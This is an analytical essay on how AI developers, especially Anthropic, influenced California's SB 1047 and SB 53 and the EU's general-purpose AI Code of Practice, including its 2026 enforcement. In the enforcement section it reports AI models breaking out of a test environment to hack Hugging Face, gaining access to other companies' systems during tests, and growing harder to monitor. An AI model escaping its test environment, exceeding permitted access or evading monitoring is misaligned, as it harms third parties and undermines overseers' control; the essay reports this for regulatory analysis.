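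The vote counts are little evidence that Anthropic saved the bill in the legislature. The Senate passed a stricter version 32 to 1 in May, and the softened one drew nine votes against it in August. Opponents had campaigned hard over the summer, so the original text might have lost even more votes. The bill received 48 votes in the Assembly, only seven more than it needed, and a few of those may well have depended on the changes. Without a statement from one of those members, though, the claim about Anthropic is a fairly weak guess.

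In July, Anthropic blamed the broad opposition largely on provisions the bill could do without, and said that removing them could widen support. Legislators removed several of them, but OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill. In August, Amodei attributed this to the bill's backers underrating the problem of unnecessary burdens until very late. Another possible explanation is that most opponents objected to the duty of care itself, so removing other provisions would not have won them over.

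Critics say that Anthropic weakened the bill and then failed to save it, which is largely accurate as a description of events. The amendments removed the bill's specialist state office and most of the state's power to fine a careless developer before harm occurred, both changes that Anthropic had requested. In return, Wiener got Anthropic's assessment that the bill's benefits "likely" exceeded its costs. Anthropic had promised support only if the bill included all its requested amendments, so it broke no promise. But it did not clearly ask Newsom to sign the bill, which was the one thing it could offer that Wiener's other allies could not.

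Nothing in the veto suggests that Newsom would have signed the July text, so the critics overreach if they mean that the August concessions deprived California of a strong law. The final bill, with its release ban, annual audits and injunctions, was still stricter than Anthropic wanted. Any lasting damage would have to come from the concessions' effect on the next bill. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The law that Wiener wrote the following year was closer in several respects to Anthropic's July letter than SB 1047 had ever been.

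## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, September 2024 to 2026

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, the European Union already had a binding law for the same kind of model. Its AI Act had entered into force on 1 August, but it set out the duties of developers of the most capable models in only a few lines. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked outside experts to turn those lines into a code of practice that companies could follow. The drafting of the code gave developers a second chance to influence the law.

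### What the AI Act requires

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. The Act identifies these mainly by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) puts the number of models above the threshold at about 33, although the code's drafters expected to cover only 5 to 15 companies at a time.

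Article 55 gives the developers of these models four duties:

1. evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks to the EU from the model's development, release or use;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules;
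4. protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

The Act does not say which tests are enough or which risks count. The EU usually leaves such details to European standards bodies, but standards can take years to write, and these duties were to apply from 2 August 2025. The code is a stopgap until the standards are ready.

A developer that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. One that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must prove its compliance another way, and Soder and Prović expected regulators to examine such companies more closely. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) stated, however, that following the code would not be conclusive evidence of compliance.

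The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Act, and in extreme cases take a model off the market. It can do this before any harm occurs, which is the kind of enforcement Anthropic had asked California to give up. EU legislators had settled these powers before drafting of the Code began, so companies could only try to influence what counted as compliance.

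### The drafters and their access to developers

The Commission appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. They divided the work among four groups covering transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and internal governance. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about catastrophic AI risk, chaired the group on technical safeguards. About 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups took part. The chairs released drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to a participant's page, *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

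*Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, describes dedicated workshops at which model developers met the chairs. It draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees.

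The other roughly 350 organisations were limited to working-group meetings and crowded plenaries. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool, other participants voted on the questions, and audience members could not unmute themselves. Sources told the investigators that the organisers never circulated minutes of the developer workshops, despite committing to do so. Campaign groups had one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and one participant recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

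The evidence of unequal access is good, because several participants described the arrangements on the record. It is less clear whether the arrangements were improper. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that one could see them as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. Google had complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber developers, but being outvoted in an online question tool matters little to a company with a seat in a small workshop.

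The investigation's second complaint was that the three consultancies helping the AI Office run the process, Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, all had commercial ties to large technology companies. Wavestone, for example, won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was working on the code. Insiders said that the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The investigators don't identify a biased summary, though one could matter. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. The two groups took the issue to the European Ombudsman in June 2025 (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

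The Commission did not answer the investigators before they published, and it still had not done so by early June, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). When the final code came out, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", which does not address the complaint about whose needs came first. The investigation contains no response from the chairs, who said in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible.

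Access seems to have become more unequal towards the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of holding bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and showing only them the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, so he was in a better position than most to know, but the article is an opinion piece and does not name the companies. A group of members of the European Parliament made a similar complaint in July. They objected, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that most developers had reportedly received the full final draft while nobody consulted Parliament on significant changes to it. They also alleged that the Commission had allowed public transparency measures to be removed at the last minute.

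### How four safety measures changed

Comparing the drafts shows what this access may have achieved. The table follows four measures from the first draft to the final text.

| Measure | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required, with tiers of severity and forecasts of dangerous capabilities | Required | Required, with risk thresholds set in advance and forecasts kept |
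| Risks every developer must assess | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Discrimination becomes optional | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| External evaluation | Independent expert testing before release | Outside assessment before and after release | Outside evaluators required, with exceptions |
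| Incident reporting | Serious incidents | Serious incidents and near misses | Serious incidents, with near misses only as supporting detail |

The safety framework is the part of the Code that owes the most to industry. Under the first draft, each developer would define tiers of severity, including one at which the risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". The draft also included an example of an "if-then" rule, under which a model with a certain capability must have certain safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy works the same way. But the Seoul commitments, made six months earlier, also used the word "intolerable", and the Act required the drafters to take international approaches into account. The drafters could therefore have worked from a published, government-backed model without relying on Anthropic's.

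The drafters also added to the companies' own policies. Soder and Prović found the final framework more specific, with templates, timelines and set points at which a developer must assess risk. The developer must also state who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking each risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) relates these rules to best practice in other safety-critical industries, so AI companies were not the only precedent.

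The list of risks was more contentious. Hugging Face, which hosts openly released models, complained in *EU AI Act* that the first draft gave too much weight to "remote and speculative risks", following definitions from "some large developers", and it thought this excluded smaller companies. Hugging Face didn't name the developers, but Anthropic's policy at the time had thresholds for two of the six risks, weapons and automated AI research. If the charge is right, the large developers had influenced the list before anyone lobbied over a draft. A panel that included Bengio would probably have put catastrophic risks on the list anyway.

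Companies then lobbied to shorten the list of mandatory risks. The second draft separated these from additional risks that developers only had to consider. In papers to member states, Google and Microsoft both argued that large-scale illegal discrimination belonged in the optional group. Corporate Europe Observatory found that they used identical wording and inferred that they had coordinated, though both may have copied the same trade association. The third draft moved discrimination to the optional group.

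This is fairly strong evidence of influence, because the request was specific, the change followed it, and campaign groups wanted the opposite. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes the drafters giving a different reason, which was that other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as data protection law, dealt better with these risks. That legal argument is reasonable, and the drafters could have reached it on their own. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act were alarmed that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had suddenly become voluntary.

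The drafters did not accept every industry request. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked them to make harmful manipulation optional as well, arguing that its danger depends on the product built around a model. They kept it on the mandatory list. They also dropped automated AI research as a separate risk, although Anthropic's policy gave it its own threshold and treated it as one of two main dangers. If the drafters drew on that policy, they did not copy all of it.

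The two sides disagreed over whether the code should require external evaluation, in which outsiders test the model itself. The third-party auditors in SB 1047 would instead have checked whether the company followed the rules. The code's first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted by The Decoder. The unsigned submission responded that the Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing, and that qualified outsiders were scarce. It proposed that the code only encourage external evaluation. Technology trade bodies also called the outside assessments burdensome, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

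The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lobbied for mandatory independent testing, according to its German register entry, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle* (2025). The think tank interface, which published Soder and Prović's brief, proposed outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor.

The final text is closer to interface's position than to the submission's. Developers must use independent evaluators unless the new model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or they search for qualified evaluators and find none. Both exceptions leave room for abuse because the developer itself compares the models and runs the search. Still, companies that wanted external evaluation to be optional did not succeed, and on this point the code goes further than anything Anthropic requested in California.

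The rules on incident reporting moved towards industry's position. The submission proposed dropping "near misses", events that could have caused serious harm but did not, because the Act mentions only serious incidents. The final text requires developers to report near misses only as part of the background to a serious incident. The deadline for a first report ranges from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to fifteen days. Regulators lose useful information as a result, because near misses are a main source of warnings in aviation and other dangerous industries.

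Staff who might reveal an unreported incident also lost protection. Soder and Prović note that earlier drafts had whistleblower provisions, but the final text only refers to the existing EU directive, which probably would not cover employees in the United States, where most of the relevant staff work.

### Whether the code copied company practice

Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, warned that the code could merely legitimise what companies already did, which is the dilution charge applied to Europe. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this charge in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*. They looked for passages matching the third draft's sixteen safety and security commitments in the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards, the reports that developers publish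 with new models. For most of the individual measures, they found relevant quotations from at least five companies.

The result makes it hard to argue that the code demanded things no developer could do. It is weaker support for the claim that the drafters copied the companies, because a quotation can be relevant to a rule without being as strict. For example, a company's statement that it sometimes invites outsiders to test its models is relevant to a rule requiring it to do so every time. The study also compared documents rather than behaviour, and it explicitly did not assess whether any company would comply with the law.

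A match found in 2025 also can't show who borrowed from whom. Companies, safety researchers and government institutes had been reading each other's work for two years, and companies could revise their frameworks while the drafts were public. With five or more companies behind most measures, any one measure is difficult to attribute to Anthropic in particular. The simplest reading is that drafters and developers worked from the same body of practice, much of which developers had written. That gave the industry influence over the code's starting point, but the mapping doesn't show that the industry dictated the result.

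A rule is not flawed just because some companies already follow it. The code turns a promise that a company could drop into something it has to justify to a regulator. How much that is worth depends on enforcement and on how much each developer can decide for itself.

### What different developers asked for

The investigation's evidence of specific requests concerns Google, Microsoft and Meta. In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and its top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Google also cast doubt on its participation. All three argued that the code went beyond the Act and would harm innovation. Google and Microsoft also objected to the copyright rules. The third draft softened these rules by replacing several firm duties with "reasonable efforts".

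OpenAI and Anthropic appear in the investigation only as guests at the developer workshops. They may have made requests that the investigation missed, because the investigators could quote only the documents they obtained, and a company can make its case in a private workshop without leaving any. The investigation cites no letter from Anthropic to the chairs like the one it sent to Sacramento, so the evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic strengthened or weakened the code.

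The Commission also had its own reasons to soften the text. It had made European competitiveness a priority, and Virkkunen promised in February 2025 that the code would create no "extra burden". Euronews (2025) reported that the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter in April objecting to the code. The Commission was therefore already inclined to agree when even the best-timed company request arrived.

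Developers gained further leverage from being able to refuse to sign the code. One campaigner told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if they refused, so the drafters had to give them enough to prevent this. Nemitz and Oueslati disagreed, because the Act binds everyone and the Commission could adopt a stricter code without any signatures. They were right about the law, but the Commission was eager to show that its rules were workable, which gave it a strong political interest in getting large American companies to sign.

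### Who signed

OpenAI and Mistral, the French developer, were the first to support the code. By 30 July 2025, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had also committed to signing. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, IBM and Cohere but not Meta. OpenAI, having signed up to the code, soon proposed that California accept compliance with the European rules in place of the state's own.

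Anthropic's support mattered less in Europe than it had in Sacramento. Its main competitor already backed the code, so Anthropic was not breaking an industry consensus against it. Signing also required less sacrifice, because the Act applied whether or not a company signed, and the code offered less paperwork and more legal certainty.

Meta announced in February 2025, months before the final text existed, that it would not sign the code. Nemitz and Oueslati take this as a sign that the decision had little to do with the code's content. Meta was still bound by the Act, but it may also have judged that it could prove compliance in its own way, or that a code written around closed models suited it badly.

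xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and has to show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. This is surprising if one thinks of the safety rules as the expensive part. It fits what a non-profit participant told Corporate Europe Observatory, that industry's resistance to external evaluation and risk mitigation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". For a company that already has a safety framework, writing another version of it costs far less than explaining where its training data came from.

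### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines, as Stan (2026) described in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

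Even before that date, in the spring of 2026, the Commission wanted access to Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model of its own. A Commission spokesperson contrasted the two companies, saying that talks with Anthropic were good but had not reached the stage of discussing access, according to the American radio station KFGO. According to the privacy association IAPP, Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Anthropic may have had security reasons for restricting a dangerous model, but on this occasion it was less forthcoming with a regulator than OpenAI, even though it campaigns for regulation.

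Two incidents gave the new powers an immediate use. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Days later, Anthropic said that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. But Commission officials told Foo (2026) that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public. The officials' account is probably the better one, since they would have received the notice, although it gives little detail on how long before publication they heard.

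The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It also asked how much access developers gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a formal request can eventually be fined for that alone.

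The AI Office also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which restores part of what the drafters cut from the code. An employee in San Francisco can now report a problem to Brussels, but the channel does not protect that employee from dismissal.

By mid-October the AI Office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. It had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog summarising a Euronews report. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. This exchange is some evidence against relying on transparency alone, because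 a developer decides what to disclose and a regulator may need other information.

In November, several think tanks, two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out another weakness in a letter to EU leaders. They wrote that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for enough staff and technical capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Without these, the Commission would be checking only the quality of developers' documents, much as critics of self-written safety frameworks had feared.

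Developers are trying to influence what replaces the code. In September 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies pushing for industry-led safety standards in Europe, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. Companies know more than regulators about how to test a frontier model, but leading the standards would let them again decide which precautions are adequate.

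By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as failures of risk assessment. Article 55 supports that argument because it expressly covers risks from a model's development, though legal experts have questioned whether the Act extends that far. If it does not, a developer could follow the code when releasing a model and still face no penalty under the Act for what the model did in the laboratory.

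## SB 53 in California, from the working group to the law in force, 2025 to 2026

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three research leaders to advise the state on frontier models. They were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Wiener later said on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast about AI and law, that two of them had opposed SB 1047 and that the third was more sympathetic to it (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025).

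### The working group's report

The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. Scholars at the institutions of the group's leaders wrote it. None of the 24 experts who reviewed the draft listed a frontier developer as an affiliation.

Companies could comment on the draft like anyone else. The group received more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter of them from industry. It summarised them without naming the senders, so outsiders cannot trace a change in the final text to one company's comment. Some commenters defended the industry's voluntary safety work. Others warned that outside evaluators were still scarce and had no agreed standards.

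A few organisations published their comments on the working group's draft report. The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* argued that in many areas the state could apply existing laws instead of writing new ones. Anthropic welcomed the draft's emphasis on transparency. It pointed out that no developer was obliged to have a safety policy, "even one entirely of their choice", or to publish one, and suggested that the government could change this with a light touch. SB 53's main provision was later very close to this suggestion.

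The working group called its approach "trust but verify". The state would trust developers to design and publish their own precautions, because they know the models best. It would verify their claims through independent risk assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. The group insisted that developers alone could not fully understand the risks of their technology, so outsiders had to test it too, with legal protection for researchers whom companies might otherwise ban.

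The group advised starting with a narrow definition of a reportable incident, so that trivial reports would not bury serious ones. It also warned against using company size to decide which developers a law covers, since small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. It said computing power could serve as a first filter, but not as the only test.

Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, according to the author list of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie review of how California is implementing the law. The list also includes a former adviser who is now at OpenAI and a co-author who now works at the state office that receives incident reports. Later jobs are poor evidence of influence on the group's 2025 report, and the group's support for independent assessment went further than anything Anthropic had asked California for.

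### What SB 53 requires

Early in 2025, before the working group had finished its report, Wiener introduced SB 53 with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, the public computing cluster and the whistleblower protections. He said he might add to the bill once the group had finished, and he did so in July. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the additions as an application of the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California's SB 53*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, calls it the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency.

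The law applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. It concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

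The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out the duties in its September analysis of the bill:

1. **Framework.** A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, the law's name for a safety framework. It has to describe the company's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, and security for model weights. The company must review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
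2. **Transparency report.** On releasing a new model, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about it. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part.
3. **Incident reports.** Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.
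4. **Internal use.** A large developer must send the same office confidential summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
5. **Whistleblowers.** A developer may not punish employees responsible for safety who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers also need an anonymous internal channel.
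6. **Honesty.** No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it did so reasonably and in good faith.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The violation need not have harmed anyone. In this respect SB 53 is stricter than the final SB 1047, which reserved its main fines for actual or imminent harm. But the fine is small, and it mostly enforces commitments that developers make themselves.

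On *Scaling Laws*, Wiener described SB 1047 as a liability law that "didn't fly" and SB 53 as a transparency law. He accepted that a company could disclose that it had no safety policy, and relied on public reaction to deter this. Under the committee's stricter account, a large developer must write a framework and comply with it. Under either account, the state cannot reject a framework for being weak.

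### How legislators narrowed the bill

The bill was considerably stronger in the summer. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, which would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The committee also required developers to disclose the capability thresholds they used, and added a revenue threshold of $100 million to exempt start-ups.

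By its hearing on 11 September, the same committee was listing thirteen ways in which legislators had since narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The most important were these:

- They dropped the audits.
- They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.
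- They took away the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers, and left the Department of Technology to advise legislators instead.
- They limited several kinds of reportable incident to cases of actual harm.
- They replaced public assessments of internal use with confidential summaries.

One late change, by contrast, broadened the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering the threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had questioned the higher figure.

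The loss of the audits matters most, because they provided most of the verification in the "trust but verify" approach. The committee noted that the audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Without them, a developer must say whether outsiders assessed its model but does not have to let any in. Removing contractors from the whistleblower protections made this worse, since many of the outsiders who test models, such as hired red-teamers, are now unprotected if they report what they find. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), critics said the final safeguards were weaker than they had sought. Wiener would presumably reply that existing law protects only people who report illegal conduct, while SB 53 also covers dangers that break no law. That is a real improvement, but only for a small group of employees.

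The lower fine of $1 million is easier to defend as a signal than as a deterrent. According to the San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit news outlet, the law's thresholds cover five Bay Area companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) with a combined value of nearly $5.7 trillion. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the outlet that even a low fine shows such companies that the rule is serious. But a delayed release could cost any of them much more than $1 million.

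Nobody has claimed responsibility for these edits. The Assembly's appropriations committee, which decides in private what bills go forward, released SB 53 on 29 August with an amendment that weakened it, and dozens of further changes followed on 5 September. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said that Anthropic had provided technical assistance and that Wiener had held talks with TechNet. Wiener could not recall many of the details twelve days later, and his staff said they were "unable to answer" questions about who had made which change.

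Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the last round of amendments, so the endorsement itself caused none of the narrowing. The prospect of an endorsement might have, if Wiener's office knew Anthropic's conditions, but no public document records such a bargain. The committee's phrase also suggests a different cause, because Anthropic was not among the bill's registered opponents in July or September.

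### Anthropic's 2024 requests against the 2025 law

SB 53 resembles the amendments to SB 1047 that Anthropic requested in a July 2024 letter. Comparing that letter with both stages of SB 53 shows when each similarity appeared.

| Subject | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 53 after July's committee changes | SB 53 after 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the framework | Company decides | Company decides, but describes them "in specific detail" | Company decides, and describes its approach to ten topics |
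| New regulator | None | None | None |
| Changing whom the law covers | An agency may only raise the threshold | Attorney general may redefine it | Department of Technology may only advise |
| Enforcement before harm | Publication, implementation, honesty and imminent risks | Any violation, up to $10 million | Failure to publish, report or follow the framework, up to $1 million |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent | The same |
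| Protected whistleblowers | Developer's own employees | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for safety |
| Catch-all category of harm | None | None | None |
| Government work | Exclude military and intelligence work | No exclusion | Excludes lawful federal activity |
| Outside audits | Not requested | Annual, from 2030 | None |
| Liability after a catastrophe | Depends partly on the framework's quality | None | None |

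SB 53 matches the letter much more closely than SB 1047 did. In 2024, legislators refused the 15-day deadline, the narrower whistleblower clause and the removal of the catch-all category, but a year later SB 53 included all three changes in some form. SB 53 also has no identity checks on cloud customers, which Anthropic had failed to get removed from SB 1047.

The fifteen-day deadline for reporting incidents is the most specific match between Anthropic's letter and Wiener's July text. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours, as did the RAISE Act, a similar bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025. The working group's principles for incident reporting set no deadline. Anthropic proposed fifteen days in its letter, which Wiener's team had read. But the EU code, which the Commission published in the same week as the July text, also uses fifteen days for some incidents, so the drafters could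 have taken the number from European practice.

Most of the resemblances between the bill and the letter were already there in July, before the lobbying of the last weeks. Only two of the September changes, removing contractors and excluding lawful federal activity, brought the bill closer to the letter. Both came while Anthropic was giving technical assistance, and the federal exclusion is an unusual enough request to suggest Anthropic's influence. But any developer with government customers would have wanted that exclusion, and the trade groups wanted the special whistleblower rules removed entirely.

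Anthropic's second set of requests, a proposal for federal legislation published in July 2025, is even closer to SB 53. As Anthropic later summarised it, developers would have to publish a framework for assessing and reducing serious risks, and release a system card (a report on a model's tests and limits) with each model. It would be illegal for them to lie about their compliance or punish employees who raised concerns. The standards would stay light and adaptable, and would apply only to established developers of the most capable models. SB 53 contains all of these elements, but Wiener's expanded text was in print by 8 July, so the proposal probably came too late to be its source. Both more likely drew on the older practice of publishing safety frameworks, as the working group also did.

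SB 53's main omission is liability. The law lets developers choose their own precautions, which Anthropic asked for in 2024, but without the liability Anthropic had offered in return. In August 2024, Amodei warned Newsom against relying on transparency alone. A year later, his company endorsed a law that relies almost entirely on transparency, though it also fines developers that break their own frameworks. Anthropic did not mention liability in the summary of its federal proposal or in the improvements it suggested when endorsing SB 53.

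Anthropic thought liability essential in 2024 but did not say in 2025 that SB 53 lacked it. This is the best evidence in the California record for the charge that the company diluted the legislation. In Anthropic's defence, the working group had not proposed a new liability rule, and Wiener had concluded that liability could not pass. Victims can also still sue under ordinary negligence law, where a published framework might help them. But Anthropic could still have pointed out the omission.

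### Other explanations for the resemblance

The governor's influence is the most obvious alternative to Anthropic's as an explanation for the law's shape. He had vetoed one bill, his own working group had recommended transparency, and his office took part in the talks that led to the late amendments. Any senator who wanted his signature in 2025 had good reason to write a disclosure bill without new agencies or bans on release. Wiener said on the podcast that he introduced the uncontroversial parts, waited for the working group's report, and then added its recommendations.

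The working group advised against thresholds based on company size. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association quoted that advice in a joint letter and asked for rules based on a model's risk instead. Anthropic wanted the law to apply only to the largest developers, and it does. Anthropic's preference prevailed over those of the working group and the trade groups, but the committee said its reason was to protect start-ups, and start-ups and their investors would probably have wanted that protection without Anthropic's involvement.

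The trade groups did better on other points. The July text required "specific detail" about a developer's tests and safeguards. The September version required only a description of the developer's approach, and the trade groups thanked Wiener for this. Three days after the change, Anthropic (2025) wrote in its endorsement that developers should have to provide more detail about their tests, evaluations and mitigations. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, a power legislators had just taken from the attorney general, and worried that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models.

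If Anthropic meant these suggestions, it did not write the September amendments, or at least not all of them. It made the suggestions too late to affect the bill and presented them as future improvements rather than conditions. The late changes that matched its known wishes all weakened the law, and the stronger provisions it had publicly wanted were not adopted. Anthropic may have argued for more in private, but it did not ask in its endorsement for the audits or the larger fines to be restored.

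OpenAI can also claim some credit for the text. It asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules. The final bill lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules as a way to comply if they are at least as strict. This is about half of what OpenAI wanted, since European rules do not count. The working group had also recommended harmonising rules across jurisdictions, so OpenAI's influence is as hard to isolate as Anthropic's.

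### What the endorsement changed

Anthropic was the only large developer to publicly support SB 53 before it passed. Google took no public position, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records no public position for Meta. OpenAI did not support the bill until after Newsom had signed it. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it.

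The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the computer industry association opposed SB 53 unless amended. Even after the September changes, they called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty. They also argued that quarterly summaries of internal use were unnecessary and that the state might fail to protect them from hackers and foreign adversaries.

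In a letter to legislators, Anthropic responded to the complaint about cost by writing that the requirements would formalise practices that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed. It added that without a law, competition might push laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Both arguments can be true, but a critic would also use the first against the bill, because a law requiring what companies already do adds little unless it stops them from cutting back.

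Wiener had publicly credited Anthropic's concerns in 2024, but in his long interview on *Scaling Laws* in October 2025 he attributed SB 53's content to the working group and did not mention the company's endorsement. The strongest statement from his office remains Mebust's remark about technical assistance, which could mean anything from correcting definitions to supplying clauses.

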